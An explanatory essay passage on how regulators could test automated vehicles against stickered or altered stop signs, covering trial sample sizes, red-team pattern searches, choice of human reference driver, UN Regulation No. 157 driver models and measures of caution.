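Even careful drivers may sometimes misread the sign, so the regulator might allow the vehicle a small margin. Suppose drivers get it right 98% of the time and the vehicle may be at most 2 percentage points worse. The regulator accepts a 5% risk of passing a vehicle that is a full 2 points worse, and wants an 80% chance of passing one that is exactly as good as the drivers. The standard formula gives the number of trials for each group:

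n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.98 × 0.02 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 606

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. About 600 drivers would each watch one approach, and the vehicle's software would process about 600 approaches. With a margin of 1 point instead of 2, the test would need about 2,400 drivers and 2,400 software approaches.

If 12 of 600 drivers misread the sign, a vehicle with 15 errors in 600 would pass. Its error rate would be 0.5 percentage points higher than the drivers', and the upper limit of the estimated difference would be 1.9 points. A vehicle with 16 errors would fail, because the upper limit would rise to 2.1 points. A vehicle exactly as good as the drivers would still fail about one trial in five.

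The 600 approaches must differ, because playing the same recording to the software 600 times would probably produce almost the same answer each time and reveal little about other conditions. The regulator should also check when the errors occur. Suppose the vehicle makes 12 errors, all in the 50 approaches at dusk. Its overall error rate is 2%, the same as the drivers', but its rate at dusk is 24%, and an attacker who discovered this would put up the stickers in the evening.

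### The next attack

Passing the test shows that one sticker pattern, on one sign and in conditions like those in the recordings, does not fool the vehicle's current software much more often than it fools drivers. This is useful evidence of protection against someone who copies the pattern from the internet.

The test reveals much less about an attacker who designs a new pattern. The calculations treat the drivers and the approaches as random samples, but future attacks are not a random sample. The manufacturer can train its network to resist the tested pattern, and an attacker can then search for a new one that fools the retrained network.

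Adding more fixed patterns helps only a little. If a vehicle resisted 59 patterns chosen at random from a large collection, the regulator could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the collection would fool it. This would be a good result for ordinary corruptions, but an attacker needs only one pattern that works.

It would be better to hire a team to attack the vehicle, applying the limit on an attacker's means proposed earlier by fixing the team's budget, deadline and level of access to the software. The regulator would then show drivers only the patterns that had fooled the vehicle, much as Bartoldson and colleagues asked people only about the pictures that had fooled their network. If the team tried 1,000 patterns and eight worked, showing each of the eight to 300 drivers would require 2,400 drivers, instead of 300,000 for all 1,000 patterns. Every pattern that fooled the vehicle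 but not the drivers would violate containment.

This approach combines a search for the worst case with a measurement of human vision, but it cannot prove that a vehicle is secure. If the team finds nothing in a month, another team with more time or a new method might still succeed. A mathematical guarantee can cover changes that nobody has tried, but only within a limit that someone can write down, and the experiment with certified digits shows that such a limit can be a very poor match for human perception. The regulator would therefore need to repeat the search when the manufacturer changes the network or researchers publish a stronger attack.

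## Which human should be the reference, and how long may they look?

In the trial proposed for the stickered stop sign, licensed drivers watch videos of a car approaching a junction. Other people, or the same people with less time, might give a different result for the same sign. Suppose 70% of people read it correctly after a fifth of a second and 98% after three seconds. Suppose also that H, the set of scenes that careful drivers read correctly, includes a scene only when at least 95% of people read it correctly. The sign then belongs to H if people have three seconds to look, but not if they have a fifth of a second. A vehicle that misreads the sign therefore violates the containment requirement only if H is based on the three-second test. In general, the requirement becomes stricter when people are tested under better viewing conditions.

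### How long a driver has to read a sign

The crowd workers in Hu and colleagues' experiments saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. A car at 30 miles per hour travels less than three metres in that time. Drivers usually have longer, and the British eyesight rule gives a rough idea of how much longer.

Drivers in Britain must be able to read a modern number plate from 20 metres in good daylight, with glasses or contact lenses if they need them. The characters on the plate are 79 millimetres tall. Someone who can only just read them should be able to read letters three times as tall, about 240 millimetres, from about 60 metres. To stop in time, the driver has to recognise the sign before the distance left is shorter than the car's stopping distance. The time for looking is therefore

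t = (D − d) ÷ v

where D is the distance at which the sign becomes readable, d is the stopping distance and v is the speed. At 30 miles per hour, the Highway Code gives a typical stopping distance of 23 metres, which leaves (60 − 23) ÷ 13.4, or about 2.8 seconds. At 40 miles per hour only 1.3 seconds remain. A driver who can read the same letters from twice as far away has 7.2 seconds at 30 miles per hour.

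Drivers cannot spend all of this time on the sign, because they also check their mirrors and watch other people, but they may recognise a red octagon well before they can read the word on it. Either way, most drivers have much more than 200 milliseconds, so experiments with such brief views probably leave out of H some scenes that drivers would read correctly.

The benefit of extra viewing time depends on the alteration. Extra time largely undid the effect of the attacks that Elsayed and colleagues designed, but made little difference to the stronger ones that Gaziv and colleagues tested. A regulator therefore cannot apply one correction to all results from brief views, and would have to test people using realistic drives towards the altered object.

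Context also matters, because it can help or mislead a driver. A driver who sees a red octagon at the end of a side road, with a thick white line across the lane, knows to stop even if a sticker covers half the word. But someone who has driven along a road for years may carry on at 40 after the limit has dropped to 30. A cropped picture of a sign removes both effects. The eyesight test does too, because the driver is standing still, has plenty of time and knows to read a number plate.

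### Giving people and machines a fair test

In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows psychology's distinction between competence, which is what a person or machine is able to do, and performance, which is what they actually do in particular circumstances. A person who misreads a sign after seeing it for 200 milliseconds may be able to read it with more time. A network may fail on a photograph because the picture is too coarse, rather than because it has learned nothing about signs.

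Firestone argues that a fair comparison has to allow for the different limits of people and machines. Researchers can give the machine humanlike limits, as Elsayed and colleagues did when they blurred pictures roughly as the eye does. Researchers can also give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each.

This is good advice for finding out whether people and networks see in similar ways, but a regulator has a different purpose. If a car's camera is too coarse to read a sign from 60 metres, showing drivers equally coarse pictures would make the comparison fairer, but it would excuse a dangerous camera. For a safety test, it makes more sense to give both the driver and the vehicle the view and the time they would have on the road. The vehicle could then use all its sensors, its map and its memory of earlier images.

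Firestone's argument is still a useful warning against handicapping people by accident. Suppose the drivers in the trial watch a screen 1,920 pixels wide that shows a 60-degree view of the road. That gives them 32 pixels per degree, about half the detail that a person with normal eyesight can make out. To read a sign, they would have to get closer to it than on a real road. Some readable signs would then drop out of H, and the vehicle would not be blamed for misreading them. A sharper screen or a test track would avoid this.

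### From learner to examiner

British learners have to pass a hazard perception test, in which they watch 14 video clips and respond when they see a hazard developing, such as a pedestrian about to step into the road. Each of the 15 hazards is worth up to five points, and earlier responses score more. Learner car drivers need 44 out of 75 to pass. According to an older overview of examiner training from the DSA, the agency then responsible for driving tests, new examiners needed 57. The test could therefore support two different definitions of a competent driver.

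However, it measures how soon people notice ordinary hazards, not whether they can read an altered sign. A regulator could use the scores to choose participants for a trial but would still have to test them on the altered sign.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a demanding reference driver for automated lane keeping systems. According to the British consultation paper *Automated vehicles*, RDW defines a careful and competent driver as one proficient enough to enter examiner training at the CBR, which runs Dutch driving tests. The Netherlands was already interested in testing cars like drivers in 2018, when, according to RDW slides, the transport minister spoke of creating a driving licence "for the car itself".

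The Dutch definition is more specific than the British draft, which only requires data about human drivers to represent people who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. It could also be stricter. If 90% of ordinary careful drivers and 97% of prospective examiners read a faded sign correctly, the sign belongs to H only when the examiners are the reference. Some members of the British public might prefer the stricter standard. In the government's workshops, one participant suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark, and others liked the idea.

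But admission to examiner training is evidence of good driving, not of unusual skill at reading signs through paint and stickers, so the two groups might do equally well on many attacks. It would also be hard to recruit enough people of examiner standard for every new attack, because the trials proposed earlier needed between 300 and 2,400 drivers.

A vehicle test could usefully borrow from how Britain recruits driving examiners. Under DVSA's *Driving Examiner Recruitment Assessment Drive* (2025), applicants drive for about 45 minutes on various types of road. For about five of those minutes, they say aloud what they observe, how they prioritise risks and what they plan to do. DVSA's *Car driving test* requires learners to drive for at least 30 minutes.

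The spoken part gives the assessor evidence of what the driver noticed as well as what the driver did. A tester could get similar evidence from a vehicle that records which objects it detects and when, but an end-to-end system may keep no such record.

DVSA and the Vehicle Certification Agency have already adapted the examiners' assessment framework into a set of behavioural competencies for automated vehicles. Officials will use these first for commercial pilots with no safety driver and, according to the consultation paper, expect them to help with authorisation later. In the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), the competencies are a supporting assessment rather than a driving test that a car passes or fails in one go. Officials also audit the company's processes, examine its safety case and check its evidence with spot tests on roads, tracks and in simulation.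 The track would be a good place to test a stickered sign, since a mistake there would hurt nobody.

Examiners' judgements of what is "competent" still have to be turned into numbers. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes a method in which expert assessors record their opinion of a person's driving during a session. Engineers can then work out which following distances the assessors consider acceptable. So far there is a proof of concept for following other cars on motorways, and extending the method to other situations and to driving cultures across Europe would take much more work. For perception, assessors could judge how fast a driver may approach a sign that the driver cannot yet make out.

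### The two driver models in UN Regulation No. 157

A regulator can also use a mathematical model as the reference driver. UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping contains two such models. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) explain in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles in international regulations* that these are meant to separate preventable motorway collisions from unpreventable ones. The models cover a car that cuts in, a car that changes lane and reveals a slower one ahead, and a car in front that brakes.

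One is a reaction-time model from Japan. Its developers set its values using emergency braking experiments with trained drivers, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023). In a cut-in, the simulated driver does not respond until the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes only if the cars are less than two seconds from colliding at their current speeds. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s², which is an emergency stop.

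At 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, the car travels a long way before the brakes come on:

27.8 × (0.4 + 0.75) ≈ 32 metres

The vehicle needs about 91 metres in total to stop, but this figure depends a great deal on which human is the reference, because other sources imply different reaction times. The Highway Code's thinking distances correspond to about 0.67 seconds, or 19 metres at this speed. The 2025 call for evidence mentions 1.6 seconds as reasonable in court, which would give 44 metres.

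The other model, the fuzzy safety model, brakes in proportion to the risk. "Fuzzy" means that it treats danger as a matter of degree and not as a yes or no question. It calculates two scores from 0 to 1, one for whether the situation calls for more defensive driving and one for whether a collision is imminent. While the collision score is zero, the braking is

deceleration = 4 × (defensive driving score) m/s²

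A score of 0.25 therefore gives gentle braking of 1 m/s². Once the collision score rises above zero, the braking can reach 6 m/s².

Both models receive the other car's exact position and speed from the simulation. In the reaction-time model, the simulated driver always perceives the danger correctly after a 0.4-second delay. Neither model can represent a driver who misreads a sign or mistakes a painted wall for open road. They can help show whether a driver who sees a danger has time to brake, but not whether a driver would see it. JAMA, the Japanese car industry body whose framework is the background to the reaction-time model, covers disturbances to perception in a separate annex of its *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0*.

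To test perception, engineers would also have to measure how well people read signs. If 98% of drivers read a particular altered sign correctly after one second, the simulated driver could begin its braking delay after one second in 98% of runs and miss the sign in the other 2%. Every new kind of sign or sticker would need its own measurements.

The regulation provides a precedent for fixing how long somebody may look. Its 2021 text, reproduced by the legal research site Lexploria, requires a lane keeping system to avoid a car that cuts in only if, among other conditions, the car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. A rule on signs could also set a minimum viewing time, preferably one that depends on speed.

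### How the models compare with real drivers

*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes, recorded in an American study of the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each, a slower car cut in abruptly, and the driver braked and avoided it. The researchers reconstructed how the cars had moved, then replaced the driver's braking with each model's response. With no braking, 24 of the 38 near-crashes would have been crashes.

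The reaction-time model braked in 34 of the events. In 27 of those it braked later than the real driver had, and the median delay across all 34 was half a second. It crashed in three events, all with the other car moving sideways quickly, but the model's perception and braking delays are the same however fast a car cuts in. When real drivers braked, the other car was still entirely in its own lane in 63% of events, compared with 35% for the model.

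The fuzzy model never crashed. It braked earlier than the driver in 28 of the 38 events, and in five of those it braked more than two seconds earlier. Its median lead across all 38 events was 0.7 seconds. In one event, it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the reaction-time model seems neither competent nor careful, and that the fuzzy model may be too careful.

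Three crashes in the 24 events where somebody had to brake are compatible with a true crash rate anywhere from about 3% to 32%. The comparison also favours the real drivers, because the team selected near-crashes, in which by definition nobody crashed. The selection probably makes little difference, since only three of the 685 events they started from were crashes.

The drivers' age matters more. Two-thirds were under 35, and younger drivers tend to detect hazards more slowly. The team excluded events involving distraction, but they still think these drivers were closer to average or below average than to careful and competent. If so, a good model of a careful driver should brake earlier than they did, which would count further against the reaction-time model and justify some of the fuzzy model's early braking.

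The reference model's reaction time affects which vehicles pass. If the model reacts too late, it will classify some preventable crashes as unpreventable, and a vehicle that causes them is excused, while a model that reacts too early can set a standard that people cannot meet. For example, the fuzzy model begins to slow down when a car in the next lane drifts slightly. When the car swerves across a second later, the model avoids it only because it had already braked for a drift that a careful person would have ignored.

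Olleja and colleagues recommend that driver models account for urgency, for instance by using the other car's sideways speed. They also want developers to test such models on crashes and near-crashes, not only on everyday traffic, and to compare when the models brake as well as whether they crash. They take no position on whether regulations should include driver models.

A test's result also depends on how the tester describes the situation. UN Regulation No. 157 reduces a cut-in to a few numbers, such as the cars' initial speeds. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) ran driver models on manoeuvres recorded on German motorways, once as they happened and once in simplified form. The choice of simplification significantly affected which simulations ended in failure. A photograph of a sign simplifies a junction much more, so a regulator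 should check whether results from photographs hold on real approaches to junctions.

### Attention and anticipation

Waymo compares its vehicles with a hypothetical reference driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"). Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) explains that this driver is always attentive and never tired.

The model behind it, which Engström and colleagues at Waymo published in 2024, is based on surprise. As Olleja and colleagues describe it, drivers update their beliefs when events breach their expectations. For example, a driver expects the car in the next lane to continue straight and responds as it becomes clear that it will not. A sudden swerve breaches that expectation sooner than a slow drift does, so this model could account for urgency, which the reaction-time model does not. Olleja and colleagues suggest considering it for future benchmarks.

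But a driver can be attentive without being careful. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who had run out from behind a parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo argued that the incident showed the safety benefit of its system, and supporters argued that a human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. According to Changing Lanes, Koopman objected that a careful driver would have slowed down before the child ran out, because of the double-parked cars, the crossing guard and the children on the pavements.

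Suppose a child steps out 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h. On the reaction-time model's figures, the car covers almost 10 metres before the brakes come on and hits the child at about 28 km/h. At 15 km/h, a driver with the same reactions stops in about seven metres. If the reference driver starts at the vehicle's actual speed, the collision at 30 km/h counts as unavoidable, even though driving more slowly could have prevented it.

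Changing Lanes is sympathetic to Koopman's standard but points out that professional drivers differ in how cautious they are near schools, and that we usually decide who was careless only after a crash. Engineers need to know in advance how cautious a vehicle should be. If every crash counts as proof that the vehicle should have gone more slowly, a vehicle that crashes can never have been cautious enough. Changing Lanes proposes fixed requirements for places where the danger is obvious beforehand, such as school zones during operating hours and active roadworks. Elsewhere, companies would have to disclose what the vehicle perceived and how it responded, but a bad outcome would not automatically mean that the vehicle was at fault.

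### When the driver is unsure about a sign

An attentive driver and a careful driver may also respond differently to a tampered sign. Attention helps if the sign looks odd. But a convincing fake looks normal, so a driver who reacts only to surprises may not respond until another car appears from the side. A driver who follows Koopman's advice also considers the junction, and approaches slowly if it is hard to see whether anything is coming.

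Slowing down also gives the driver longer to look. The driver with borderline eyesight had 2.8 seconds to read the sign at 30 miles per hour. At 20 miles per hour the stopping distance falls to 12 metres, and the time rises to (60 − 12) ÷ 8.9, or 5.4 seconds. A test that shows everyone the same video at the same speed doesn't let them slow down, which is one of the main ways careful people avoid mistakes.

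A vehicle could follow the same policy. Let q be the probability that an unclear sign is a stop sign, L the average harm from driving past a stop sign and c the cost of slowing down for no reason. Slowing down is the better choice when

q > c ÷ (c + L)

If driving past a stop sign is 1,000 times as harmful as slowing down needlessly, the vehicle should slow down whenever q, the probability that the sign is a stop sign, is above about 0.1%. In the sticker experiment, "Stop" sometimes had the second-highest score, close behind the wrong label. In those cases, a car that followed this rule would slow down even though its network had misread the sign, while a car that acted only on the highest score would keep going.

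In practice, a network's scores are not reliable probabilities, so a vehicle can misread a sign with high confidence and have no reason to slow down. A car that was too cautious, slowing at every slightly dirty sign, would hold up traffic, and Olleja and colleagues warn that a vehicle that brakes as early as the fuzzy model could be a hazard to the cars around it. A tester would therefore also need to measure needless braking at normal signs.

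Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, propose rating caution separately from awareness and discernment. Measures of caution would include how much stopping distance the vehicle leaves itself, while measures of awareness and discernment would include how accurately and how quickly it perceives things. It is a proposal without test results, but the separation is useful here because the two kinds of test cover different signs:

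| What careful drivers do at the sign | What a recognition test requires | What a caution test requires |
|---|---|---|
| Read it correctly and respond normally | The vehicle reads it correctly | The vehicle does not slow down needlessly |
| Cannot make it out and slow down | Nothing | The vehicle slows down too |
| Misread it with confidence | Nothing | Nothing |

When a sign is mostly covered in paint, the vehicle's caution is a better test than the containment requirement. The requirement excludes such a sign because drivers cannot read it, but careful drivers still do not speed past it, so a vehicle that did would be driving worse than they do.

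For a sign under infrared light, correct recognition is the better test, because a vehicle that confidently misreads the sign could still pass a test of caution. Using both tests would therefore be best. Critics who find the human standard too weak are concerned with a fake sign that convinces everyone, and neither test would help with that.

To set the requirement for caution, the regulator would need to know how much careful drivers slow down at each doubtful sign. A recorded video does not slow down when someone brakes, so this part of the trial would need a driving simulator or a track. The regulator could then require the vehicle to approach no faster than, for example, 85% of the drivers did.
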